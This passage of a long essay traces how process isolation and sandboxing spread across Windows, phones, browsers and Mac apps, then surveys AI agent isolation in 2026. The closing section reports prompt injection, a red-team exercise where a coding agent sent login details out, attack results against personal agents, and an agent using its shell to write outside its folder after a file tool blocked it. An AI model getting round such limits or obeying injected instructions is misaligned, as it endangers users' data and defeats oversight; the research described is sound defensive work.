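A more recent disaster began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, which watches business computers for attacks. Part of Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can stop the whole machine. About 8.5 million PCs crashed, and many kept restarting without recovering. Geller (2026) reports that the outage paralysed airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion.

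Process isolation did not fail that day, because CrowdStrike's code ran inside the kernel, like the graphics code that Microsoft had moved there in 1996. Security companies had good reasons to run code there. According to a Windows expert whom Geller interviewed, a kernel driver can inspect a new process and stop it before it does anything, while an ordinary program can detect it only afterwards. An ordinary program is also easier for malware to shut down.

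Microsoft therefore had to offer a substitute before it could ask these companies to leave the kernel. It met with them in September 2024 and began designing the Windows endpoint security platform. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025. Microsoft released the platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage. In March 2026, Geller had still thought customers might wait years for results.

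With the new platform, Windows does the monitoring and passes information about files, processes and settings to the security product, which runs as an ordinary process. The product can have Windows block something. If the product causes trouble while the computer is starting, Windows can recover. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists products from eight companies, including Microsoft. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027.

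The move is only partial so far. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, expects the new versions to rely far less on kernel drivers but not to abandon them. CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel protection. Microsoft has also tightened the rules for other companies' drivers. Windows 11 26H2 no longer trusts an older class of them by default, except those on an approved list.

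### Which disasters change a design

Public failures did change Windows, but the amount of harm is a poor guide to which ones did.

| Failure | Could people identify the cause? | Who could change the design? | Was a fix ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in Windows 95 and 98 | Rarely | Microsoft | Yes, but NT was too expensive for most homes until about 1998 | No direct response |
| ILOVEYOU | Yes, an email attachment | Microsoft | Yes, blocking such attachments | A change to Outlook |
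| Blaster | Yes, a flaw in one service | Microsoft | Yes, the firewall in Windows XP | Firewall on by default after a year |
| Programs with too many rights | Rarely | Microsoft and thousands of software makers | No, many programs would have failed | UAC in 2007, with a stricter version still optional |
| CrowdStrike outage | Yes, one faulty update | Microsoft and the security companies | No | A partial replacement after 28 months |

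A disaster seems most likely to change a design when people can identify its cause, a particular vendor is responsible and a fix is available. Blaster met all three conditions, and Microsoft took only a year to respond because it had already written the firewall. The cause of the CrowdStrike outage was just as clear, but there was no replacement for kernel access, so the work took more than twice as long. These are a few well-known cases from one company's history, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

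The vendor blamed for a failure may also not be the one that can prevent a repeat. CrowdStrike wrote the faulty update, but only Microsoft could give security products a safer place to run. Microsoft had long been uneasy about other companies' code in the kernel, according to Geller. But Microsoft also sells a competing security product, Defender, and Cimpanu says it involved rival vendors in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favouring Defender. The outage gave Microsoft and those vendors a reason to do work that Microsoft would have found hard to impose alone.

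No disaster was blamed mainly on excessive rights. When a virus damaged a family's PC, people could blame the virus's author, the person who opened the attachment or the flaw that let it in. The administrator account made some of the damage worse, but it was seldom the obvious cause, and removing it would have broken programs that the family used every day. Microsoft could turn on a firewall and satisfy most of its critics without limiting what any program could do with its user's files.

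## What phones, browsers and desktop app stores show about the four causes

Windows programs kept almost unrestricted access to their user's files, but phone makers limited what each app could reach almost from the start. The PC had all four proposed causes of delay, at least for some of the time, so its history alone can't show how much each one mattered. Phones, web browsers and desktop app stores are useful comparisons because each lacked at least one of the causes.

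### The iPhone's first year

The first iPhone, released in June 2007, ran a cut-down version of Mac OS X, so it already isolated processes from one another. But *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone* (Miller, Honoroff and Mason, 2007) found that every process handling data from the network ran as the superuser, the Unix account with unlimited rights, so an attacker who took over any of them controlled the phone.

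The three researchers proved this within three weeks of the phone's release. They built a web page that exploited a flaw in the browser, and an unmodified iPhone that opened the page sent them its owner's text messages, contacts, call history and voicemail. They advised Apple to run apps from an ordinary account and to wall off each app's data, so that the browser could not read text messages.

Apple had relied on keeping outside programs off the iPhone and removing features that attackers might exploit. It had also hidden most of the phone's files from connected computers. Miller and colleagues thought this did little against remote attackers and served mainly to keep the iPhone exclusive to the phone company AT&T. That fits the theory that vendors first build the protection that earns them money.

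In January 2008 Apple moved most of the main apps out of the superuser account but put them all in one shared account called "mobile". Miller told Cult of Mac that an attacker who broke into one app could still reach the others.

The iPhone began separating apps from one another when the App Store opened in July 2008. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* dates the iPhone's sandbox, an enforced boundary around what a program can reach, to "the dawn of iOS apps". In October 2007, Steve Jobs had told developers that they would have to wait several months for programming tools, because Apple wanted to open the phone to them while protecting users from malware. Time-sharing had created a similar need for protection in the 1960s.

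### A user account for every Android app

Google's Android, which went on sale in October 2008, reused a mechanism from time-sharing. Android runs on Linux, whose kernel can stop one user of a shared computer from opening another user's private files. Android normally gives each app its own user account at installation, so the kernel also stops a game from opening a banking app's private files.

An app needs permission to use shared resources such as the contact list or the camera. Early versions of Android listed these permissions before installation, and the owner had to accept them all or do without the app. Later versions ask about the sensitive ones when the app first needs them.

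Neither company had existing phone apps to break. A phone game that tried to save its scores in a protected folder, as the Windows XP game described earlier did, would fail the first time its developer tested it. Hardware was no obstacle either, since the first iPhone had an MMU and 128 MB of memory, twice what Microsoft had specified for Windows 2000.

Apple and Google introduced their sandboxes when hardly any apps existed, so they had few programs to lose. Competition for developers should still have discouraged them from adding restrictions. The sandbox probably also helped the app stores, because people had less to fear from trying an app by an unknown developer.

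Apple also reviewed every app and could refuse those that broke its rules. Android shows that this control wasn't essential, because Android users could install apps from outside Google's store and the kernel confined them in the same way as apps from the store.

### From one process to one process per site

Until 2008 the main browsers ran every open page in a single process. If one page crashed the browser, the user lost every page. A flaw in the code that displays pages could also give an attacker the browser's rights, which on most home PCs were administrator rights.

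Google launched Chrome that September. It displayed pages in sandboxed processes called renderers, while a separate browser process with more rights handled files and the network. This made it much harder for a hostile page to install malware. But it didn't reliably separate websites from each other, because a page could embed a second site in a frame, and both usually shared a renderer. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, early Chrome also reused renderers to save memory when too many were open.

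Suppose a user who is logged in to webmail visits a hostile page that embeds the webmail site in a frame. The browser forbids the page from reading the frame, but if both are in the same process, an attacker who takes over that process can read the user's messages. Site Isolation, which Google turned on in 2018, puts the frame in a separate process.

| Design | What a crash closes | What an attacker can reach by taking over a page's process |
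|---|---|---|
| One process for everything | The whole browser | Every open site and the user's files |
| Chrome, 2008 | Pages sharing that renderer | Other sites, but not the user's files directly |
| Site Isolation, 2018 | Pages from one site sharing that renderer | Mostly data from the same site |

Separate processes alone did not stop a hostile page from requesting the user's private data as if it were an image. The browser would fail to display it, but the data would already be in the page's memory. Chrome therefore checks such responses before they reach the renderer and blocks certain types that often hold private data. It still lets images from other sites through, because many ordinary pages need them.

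### What Spectre changed

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, these processors start running instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them. Suppose code on an attacker's web page tries to read item 5,000 in a list of 100. The program's check would reject that number, but the processor predicts that the check will pass and reads whatever is stored at that position, perhaps one letter of a password. The attacker's code then uses that letter to choose a second location to read.

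When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the second location remains in its cache, so reading it again is faster than reading its neighbours. The page can time these reads to find which location the processor used, and therefore the letter. The MMU doesn't raise a fault, because all of this memory belongs to the page's own process.

Site Isolation keeps other sites' passwords out of the process that an attacker can read, but it doesn't repair the processor. Some related attacks cross process boundaries, and those needed fixes from chip makers and operating-system vendors.

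Browser makers first tried less demanding defences. They made the browser's clocks less precise, which also harmed legitimate web programs, and changed how they compiled pages' code, which slowed some tasks by up to 15 percent. Three Google engineers, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, judge both defences incomplete in *Site Isolation* (2019). Chrome dropped them on computers running Site Isolation, which recovered some of the lost speed.

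The same paper gives measurements from Chrome users on Windows in October 2018:

| Total memory used by Chrome | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | 13% |
| Median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 9% |

The number of renderers rose much more, by about half at the 99th percentile, but each one was smaller. Pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to show their first content, although returning to a recent page could take 28 percent longer.

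The median increase of 75 MB was more memory than the average new desktop had in 1999. But Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) reports that by July the company had turned on Site Isolation for 99 percent of desktop users. It left out the other 1 percent to monitor and improve performance.

Phones had less memory to spare than desktops. The Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* announced in October 2019 that Chrome for Android would isolate only sites where users enter passwords. Chromium's *Site Isolation* explains that Chrome isolates only some sites on Android to reduce overhead. Limited hardware can therefore still restrict isolation, although it stopped being a good reason to avoid it on desktops long ago.

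### A public flaw and a nearly finished fix

The disaster explanation is weaker than the six months between Spectre's disclosure and Chrome's response suggest. Google's engineers had already been working on Site Isolation for years, to contain attackers who exploited bugs in the renderer. The project took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Companies could turn it on in December 2017, a month before Spectre became public. Google's own researchers had reported the flaw to chip makers that June, so it could have influenced the schedule before the disclosure, but it couldn't have started the project.

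Spectre made Google more willing to let Chrome use extra memory. Reis and colleagues write that the Chrome team accepted this because the new attacks were severe and the other defences had drawbacks. As with Blaster, the response was fairly quick because most of the work was already done.

Old websites were a smaller obstacle than old Windows programs had been. Browsers had long blocked pages from reading other sites' data, so few pages depended on sharing a process. Google received about 20 reports of bugs in its implementation, none serious enough for it to turn the feature off.

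Chrome still weakened the design in places to stay compatible with existing sites. Up to 13.4 percent of page loads used an old feature that lets related addresses, such as mail.example.com and shop.example.com, act as one, so Chrome puts all of example.com inside one boundary. Its filter also inspects the content of each response, because servers often label files wrongly. If Chrome had relied on the labels alone, it would have blocked about 20 percent of the responses it checked, instead of less than 1 percent.

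The greatest obstacle was Chrome's own code. Programmers had written the page-display code on the assumption that every frame was in the same process, so even the "find in page" command needed changes. This kind of delay doesn't fit neatly under any of the four explanations, because the old code belonged to Google and no customer would have complained if Google had replaced it sooner.

### Firefox and its add-ons

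Firefox, made by the nonprofit Mozilla, displayed the same websites on the same computers, but it had much more old software to keep working. Since 2004, its users had installed thousands of add-ons that could change almost any part of the browser and work directly on an open page, much as extensions had changed the classic Mac OS. These add-ons relied on the page and the browser's own code running in one process.

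Old add-ons could directly access only pages in their own process, so moving pages into another process would break them. Mozilla wrote a compatibility layer to pass requests between the processes, but it was slow and didn't work for every add-on. In August 2016 Mozilla began giving pages a separate process, starting with users who had no add-ons. In November 2017 it ended support for old add-ons. Developers had to rewrite them for a more limited interface, similar to Chrome's, and some add-ons disappeared because the new interface lacked functions they needed.

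Chrome had avoided this problem by starting with separate processes and adding extensions later. Firefox reached the same basic design about eight years later. Old software probably explains much of the gap, although Mozilla also had far less money than Google.

Mozilla could separate individual sites only after that. gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* reports that Mozilla planned its first milestone for February 2019 and needed work from nearly every Firefox engineering team. The feature reached all desktop users in December 2021, almost four years after Spectre. Unlike Google, Mozilla did not have a nearly finished fix when the flaw became public.

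### The Mac App Store's rule

Apple added a sandbox to Mac OS X in 2007 but used it almost entirely for its own system processes. It gave other developers a practical version in 2011 and required it in the Mac App Store from June 2012. According to Apple's *App Sandbox*, the rule still applies. Developers who sell programs elsewhere can leave the sandbox out.

A sandboxed word processor starts with access to little beyond its own folder. When the user opens a letter, macOS shows the file dialog from outside the program and then grants the program access to the chosen file. Choosing the file gives permission, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate prompt. For other resources, such as the microphone or the network, the developer must declare an entitlement, which Apple can question during its review.

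Two studies counted how many Mac programs used the sandbox. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 13,000 apps from Apple's store and the download site MacUpdate. *R+R* (Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova) repeated the work with apps collected from December 2023 and added open-source programs.

| Source of the apps | Sandboxed in 2017–18 | Sandboxed in 2023–24 |
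|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 94% | 99% |
| MacUpdate | 11% | 26% |
| Open-source programs | Not tested | 18% |

The rise at MacUpdate is less certain than it looks, because the later study got usable results from only 564 of the site's apps. The gap between Apple's store and the others is too large to doubt, but the store's rule may not explain all of it, because developers whose programs need broad access have good reason to sell them elsewhere.

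Apps available on both the store and MacUpdate give a fairer comparison. Blochberger and colleagues found 173 of them. The store version was sandboxed for 147, but 94 of those (64 percent) had an unsandboxed version on MacUpdate. The developers had already made these apps work in a sandbox, and most still offered a version without one. Some MacUpdate versions may have been out of date, and others may have had extra features that the sandbox would block.

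One developer quoted in *10th Anniversary of the Mac App Store* complained that the store's rules banned or severely limited every app they sold. As in the used-car problem, buyers gave developers little reason to accept such limits, partly because buyers couldn't easily see which apps had them. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) points out that the Finder, the Mac's file manager, doesn't show whether an app runs in a sandbox. The 2019 study also found no link between the rights an app held and its rating in the store.

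Apple made allowances for old software even in its own store. Almost all the unsandboxed apps there in 2018 dated from before the sandboxing rule, and Apple had apparently let their developers keep updating them. Since Mojave, released in 2018, macOS has also asked for the user's consent before an unsandboxed app can read certain private data. This protects users less than a full sandbox does, but it requires much less work from developers.

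### Windows app containers

Microsoft introduced a similar sandbox, the app container, with Windows 8 in 2012. It was required for the new tablet-style apps in Microsoft's store, but developers could still write ordinary desktop programs, and most did. Microsoft later allowed ordinary programs into the store without a container. A gatekeeper can enforce a sandbox only if developers want what the gatekeeper offers, and Windows developers could reach their customers without the store.

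In 2023 Microsoft offered a way to put ordinary programs in containers too. Sanfilippo (2023), in *Win32 App Isolation*, explains that the feature was optional and that developers had to package their programs specially to use it. It could therefore limit the damage from a flaw in an honest developer's program, but a malicious developer would leave it out. According to Microsoft's *App isolation release notes*, a program packaged this way runs with full trust on versions of Windows that don't support isolation.

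Comparable counts for Windows are hard to find, but Microsoft's recent work suggests that most of the familiar desktop programs still run outside containers. In February 2026, Microsoft promised smartphone-style prompts when a program tries to use files, the camera or the microphone (*Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*). It plans to introduce them in phases and says well-behaved existing programs will continue to work.

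Windows Central's *Windows 11 is finally fixing a major desktop app privacy flaw* found part of this in a test version that August. Until then, a user who wanted to let Chrome use the webcam had to allow it for desktop programs in general. *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026) reports that a beta version of 30 October let users control access to the camera, microphone and location for each desktop program. Programs that already had access keep it. The controls don't cover files, and a typical Windows program can still read most of its user's documents, eighteen years after the iPhone's sandbox.

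### Comparing the causes

Phones and Macs together help to separate the effect of old software from that of a gatekeeper:

| | A gatekeeper requires the sandbox | No gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Little old software | iPhone apps: all sandboxed | Android apps from outside Google's store: all sandboxed |
| Much old software | Mac App Store: 99% sandboxed | MacUpdate: 26% sandboxed |

"Old software" here means other companies' programs that depended on the protection being absent. Where there was little of it, the operating system could confine every app, whether or not anyone reviewed it. On the Mac, Apple had to leave a way to run unsandboxed programs, so the store's rule mattered a great deal. The next table adds the other causes.

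| Platform and protection | Old software | Hardware cost | Gatekeeper | Public incident | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home PCs, process isolation | Much | High until about 1996 | No | None that isolation would have stopped | 16 (1985–2001) |
| Macintosh, process isolation | Much | Falling after 1994 | No | None | 7 (1994–2001) |
| iPhone, sandbox | None | Low | Yes | Only a demonstration by researchers | 1 (2007–08) |
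| Android, sandbox | None | Low | Only in Google's store | None | 0 (2008) |
| Chrome, separate page processes | None | Low | Not needed | None | 0 (2008) |
| Firefox, separate page processes | Thousands of add-ons | Low | Not needed | None | 8–9 (2008 to 2016–17) |
| Chrome, one site per process | Little | 9–13% more memory | Not needed | Spectre | 10 (2008–18) |
| Firefox, one site per process | Little after 2017 | Some extra memory | Not needed | Spectre | 4 (2017–21) |
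| Mac App Store, sandbox | Some | Low | Yes | None | 5 (2007–12) |
| Other Mac programs, sandbox | Much | Low | No | None | Unfinished after 19 |
| Windows desktop programs, sandbox | Much | Low | No | Several, but none blamed mainly on excessive rights | Unfinished after 14 |

Of the four causes, old software best explains the delays. New platforms without it got protection within about a year, while platforms with a lot of it took at least seven. The main exception is Chrome's Site Isolation, which took ten years even though few old websites held it back. Google's own code accounts for about half of that time. For the other half, attackers had easier targets, such as the Flash and Java plug-ins that browsers then supported.

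Hardware cost explains the delay well for only one period, which ended on desktops in the mid-1990s. Public incidents explain even less. Phones got their sandboxes without such an incident, and Spectre sped up a project that Google had nearly finished.

The effect of vendors' incentives is harder to judge because it overlaps with the effect of old software. A vendor loses money by adding protection mainly when the protection breaks programs that customers want. The two explanations can be partly separated by looking at 94 Mac apps whose developers had a sandboxed version but also offered one without the sandbox. Compatibility with old programs can't fully explain that choice, and developers probably made it partly because buyers didn't reward sandboxing.

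The table's eleven rows cover only four companies, which learned from one another. The quickest cases also came after 2006, when engineers had already seen what worms did to Windows. That experience might explain why phones adopted isolation quickly just as well as the absence of old software does. Firefox and the Mac are evidence against this, because their makers had the same experience in the same years and still adopted isolation slowly.

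Early Symbian phones also began with little existing software, yet they are one of Anderson's examples of security added late. Isolating programs is easy on a new platform, but the platform's maker still has to want to do it.

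## How AI agents are isolated at the end of 2026

Makers of AI agents differ widely in how much isolation they want. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes and runs code on its user's computer, starts every command in a sandbox unless the user chooses a less restricted mode. OpenClaw, a free agent that can manage someone's files, email and calendar, has no sandbox by default. How an agent works determines what a sandbox can enclose.

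### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a script that prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent consists of a language model, which can only turn text into more text, and an agent runtime, an ordinary program that does everything else. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the loop that connects the two in personal agents such as OpenClaw. Coding agents work in much the same way:

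1. The runtime builds a list of messages. It contains the maker's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the user's request.
2. The runtime sends the list to the model, which replies with a request to read the script. The runtime opens the file and adds its contents to the list.
3. The runtime sends the longer list. The model now replies with a request for a web page about date formats, and the runtime downloads the page and adds its text.
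4. The model replies with a corrected script and a command that tests it. The runtime saves the script, runs the command and adds the output.
5. The model replies that the job is finished, and the runtime shows this to the user.

The test command in step 4 runs as an ordinary process. Unless the runtime restricts it, the operating system gives it all the rights of the user who started the agent, so a mistaken command could delete the family's photographs.

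By then the message list also holds the maker's instructions, the user's request, a private file and a stranger's web page. The model receives all of this as one text. If someone hid an instruction in the web page, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. The list is a little like the memory that programs shared in Windows 3.x, because material from any source can affect what happens to the rest.

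### Where a boundary could stand

A maker could put a boundary in at least four places:

| Boundary | How to build it | Effect on the invoice job | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the whole agent | Run the runtime and its commands in a virtual machine that can see one folder | A mistake can damage only that folder | Everything in the folder, and any service the agent can reach |
| Around each command | Start commands with fewer rights than the user has | The test can't write outside the project | The runtime's own file and web tools, if they run outside the sandbox |
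| Between tools | Give each tool a fresh message list and pass on only its result | The web page's text never sits beside the private file | A false result that later steps rely on |
| Between users | Keep separate messages, notes and files for each person | None, since one person uses this agent | Harm to the person whose agent it is |

Boundaries around commands are the easiest to add, because operating systems can already restrict a process. Separating users matters when an agent answers messages from a whole family or office. Time-sharing computers got memory protection because they also served several people at once.

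Separating tools is the least developed of the four. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs, much as processes exchange data through channels the kernel controls. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar approach using sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job. A sub-agent can read an untrusted page and return a few facts instead of the full text. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would have trusted the page, an attacker who misleads the sub-agent gains influence over the main agent.

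### Rules in code and rules in words

A developer who wants to keep an agent from writing to other folders can forbid it in the agent's standing instructions or have the operating system block the writes. The two methods may look identical in a demonstration because the model usually follows its instructions.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares written instructions with sandboxes using three criteria that James P. Anderson set out in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A protection mechanism should check every access, be safe from tampering by whatever it controls, and be simple enough for someone to verify. A written instruction meets none of these criteria, because the model may not follow it, hostile text in the same message list can override it, and nobody can prove in advance what a neural network will do with it. Li and colleagues judge that a sandbox enforced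 by the host computer meets all three.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a routine-looking prompt that included a request to send login details to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the agent's own user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. A sandbox that hid the login details or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak regardless of how the model interpreted the prompt.

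Code enforces only part of an approval prompt. It makes the runtime wait for an answer, but the protection is only as good as that answer. Some products can send the question to a second model instead of the user. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex with five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and both blocked the action every time. But both reviewers also read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the agent might therefore be able to influence its reviewer too, but they did not test this.

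### Four personal agents under attack

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within about five months. It runs under a user's account, and people extend it with skills, which are written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with programs attached. By May 2026, marketplaces offered more than a million skills.

By then OpenClaw also had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to Pirch and colleagues. Five were critical and 41 of high severity. The total partly reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. In February 2026 VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills. These are more worrying, because a program attached to a skill can use the agent's rights, which without a sandbox are the user's rights.

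Pirch and colleagues compare each part of such an agent with part of an operating system. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the tools to requests that programs make to the kernel, the skills to programs, the message list to memory, and the model to an untrusted user. A kernel has to protect itself whatever its users type, so on this view a runtime should enforce its limits whatever the model outputs.

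To see how far real agents do this, the researchers took the most popular project of each of four types:

- OpenClaw itself, which its developers built for a wide range of tasks.
- IronClaw, a version designed for security, which runs many of its tools in small sandboxes.
- Nanobot, which keeps its central program under 6,000 lines so that people can check it.
- NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. The kernel shows programs in a container only selected files and network connections.

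The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine, mostly with the recommended default settings, and restored a clean copy before every test. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded which files and network addresses the agent used, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Some of the sixteen attacks came from a person sending messages to the agent, and the others from a malicious skill. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

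| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
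| Protection of logs and security checks | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Each figure is the number of attacks that succeeded out of those that applied to the agent. Seven succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but four others didn't apply to IronClaw because it lacked the features they needed.

Sandboxes made the clearest difference. All five attacks in that row worked on OpenClaw, and at most one worked on each of the other agents. Nanobot blocked all five, but its sandbox is off by default because it works only on Linux. The tests ran with it on, as Nanobot's documentation recommends, so a user who left it off would have had less protection.

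NemoClaw runs the whole OpenClaw agent inside a container. This kept OpenClaw from rewriting its own program or reading stored passwords. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory still worked, because everything they needed was inside the container.

None of the four agents reliably kept one user's conversations from another user, or reliably blocked messages to people it should not have contacted. All four also put trusted and untrusted data into the same message list, where Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to separate tasks.

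The weaknesses seem to lie mainly in the runtimes rather than the model. The main tests used an open-weight model from the Qwen family, which could have been easy to fool, so the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most still worked, although some needed different wording, and the researchers could not obtain another user's data with GPT-5.5 within their budget. The exact totals matter less, because they count listing an agent's contacts the same as rewriting its program, and because all four projects were less than seven months old and changing quickly.

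### A checklist of 116 mechanisms

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues used a broader test. They listed 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in areas such as files, memory, networking and identity, and looked for a counterpart to each in AI agents. They treated the runtime as the operating system and the model as its processor, whereas Pirch and colleagues had treated the model as a user, but both groups concluded that protection has to come from outside the model.

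| Finding | Number of mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 11 | Reading a file |
| Present, but not properly enforced | 26 | A folder limit that applies to one tool and not to another |
| Present, but works differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores the conversation but not the programs that were running |
| Missing | 65 | A limit on how much memory a task may use |

Of the eleven mechanisms that carried over, seven are ordinary functions and only four are protections. All four protections separate the agent from the computer it runs on.

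The researchers based 84 of their verdicts on documentation and their own analysis. They tested 25 others by experiment, and two of those changed from "missing" to "not properly enforced". If the 84 contained errors at the same rate, about seven more would change:

84 × 2/25 ≈ 7, and 65 − 7 = 58, which is half of 116

So the main finding would hold even with a fair number of mistakes. The count is a weaker measure of danger, because a missing debugger counts as much as missing privilege separation. The computer's real operating system can also supply some of what the agent lacks. For example, Windows or Linux can limit the memory of any process, including an agent's. Li and colleagues assessed protection inside the agent, so putting the whole agent in a sandbox would not change any of their verdicts.

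### Testing three coding agents

Li and colleagues conducted thirteen experiments with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They connected all three to the same OpenAI model and ran them in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested particular actions, which showed what the runtime would block regardless of the model's output. In others, the model chose its own actions, usually in five repetitions.

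The experiments showed that a limit often applies to only one of an agent's tools. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder even in a mode that switches off the usual permission checks, but its shell tool, which runs commands, does not. In all five runs with the real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

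The agent got round the limit without a hostile instruction, because it had a task to finish and another tool that worked. The test shows that a check inside a single tool is no substitute for a limit on the process. It ran in a mode where the user has given up the kind of protection that Codex's default sandbox provides, so it doesn't show a failure of that sandbox.

Sub-agents had as much power as the agents that started them. In all 45 runs, across all three products and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. Under the principle of least privilege, a sub-agent that only reads documentation would have no right to change files.

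The model's behavior sometimes made up for a missing check. In one experiment, something else changed a file while the agent was working on it. Most of the writing tools would have let the agent overwrite that change, and only Claude Code's own file tool checked for it. The change still survived in all 99 valid runs with the real model, because the model either read the file again or added its text at the end. The agent would look safe to a user, but a different model might not behave the same way.

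Five runs can reveal a weakness, but they are too few to estimate its frequency well. A weakness that appears in all five could still have a true rate as low as 57 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The agents also ran without their interactive screens, so the experiments don't measure how often a user would have stepped in.

### What each product allows by default

| Product | Mechanism | Files it can read | Files it can write | Network access | Who has to turn the protection on |
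|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Sandbox around each command | Almost all the user's files | Project and temporary folders | None | Nobody |
| Claude Code, default mode | Approval prompts | The user's files | Whatever the user approves | Whatever the user approves | Nobody |
| Claude Code with its sandbox | Sandbox around commands | The user's files | Project folder | None at first | The user |
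| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine around the code it runs | Folders the user selects | The same folders, unless they are read-only | Approved addresses | Nobody |
| OpenClaw | None | Whatever its account can read | Whatever its account can write | Unrestricted | The user, who has to add a sandbox |
| An agent built on Microsoft Execution Containers | A container chosen to fit a written policy | Whatever the policy lists | Whatever the policy lists | Whatever the policy lists | The agent's developer |

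OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of Codex's documentation, explains that the limits also cover any program that a command starts. If the invoice test launches a second program, that program can't write outside the project either. Codex uses built-in sandbox tools on macOS, tools that users can install on Linux, and its own system on Windows. When a task needs more access, Codex asks for approval. OpenAI's *Permissions* also describes a stricter profile that only allows reading files and one that removes the sandbox.

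Letting Codex read almost everything is less dangerous while the network is off, because a command that reads a file of passwords has no direct way to send them off the computer. A user who turns on the network to download a software library removes that protection, often without thinking about the passwords.

OpenAI also makes exceptions for its own engineers. Its *Running Codex safely* describes rules that let common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without approval. Other rules block dangerous commands or require approval for them. The runtime enforces these rules, but each exception is safe only if someone judged correctly that the command is harmless.

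At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to prompt the user for approval before writing, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this reasonable because most users were developers who could understand the commands. It then added a sandbox for macOS and Linux that starts with network access blocked and allows writing only in the project folder, which cut prompts by 84 percent. Li and colleagues found in October 2026 that the default mode still relied on a prompt, so users who want the sandbox have to turn it on.

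Enforcement in code can also begin too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code read the project's settings, which could contain a command, before asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

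Phones and browsers start with stricter isolation. An agent installed as an ordinary phone app runs in the same kind of sandbox as any other app, which keeps it from doing work that involves several apps. Google and Apple control the operating systems, so they could give their own agents wider access. In a browser, Site Isolation keeps a webmail page and a hostile page in separate processes, but an agent that reads both pages into one message list brings their contents together again.

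### A virtual machine for people who don't read commands

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Claude Cowork, which does general office work. Its users are less likely to understand commands, such as one that finds and deletes temporary files, so Anthropic decided not to rely on their approval for safety. The first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and kept the user's passwords outside it. Cowork could access only two folders on the computer, the one the user had selected and the one that held its own settings.

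With that design, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so it couldn't help the user find out what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent executes. It also moved out local tool servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software on the computer, partly because some of them had to work with databases and other local programs.

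Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the agent's code can reach. That seems right for the code. But the original design had no component outside the boundary that could grant an exception, and the new design has more software outside it. The tool servers are now in roughly the same position as any other program the user installs.

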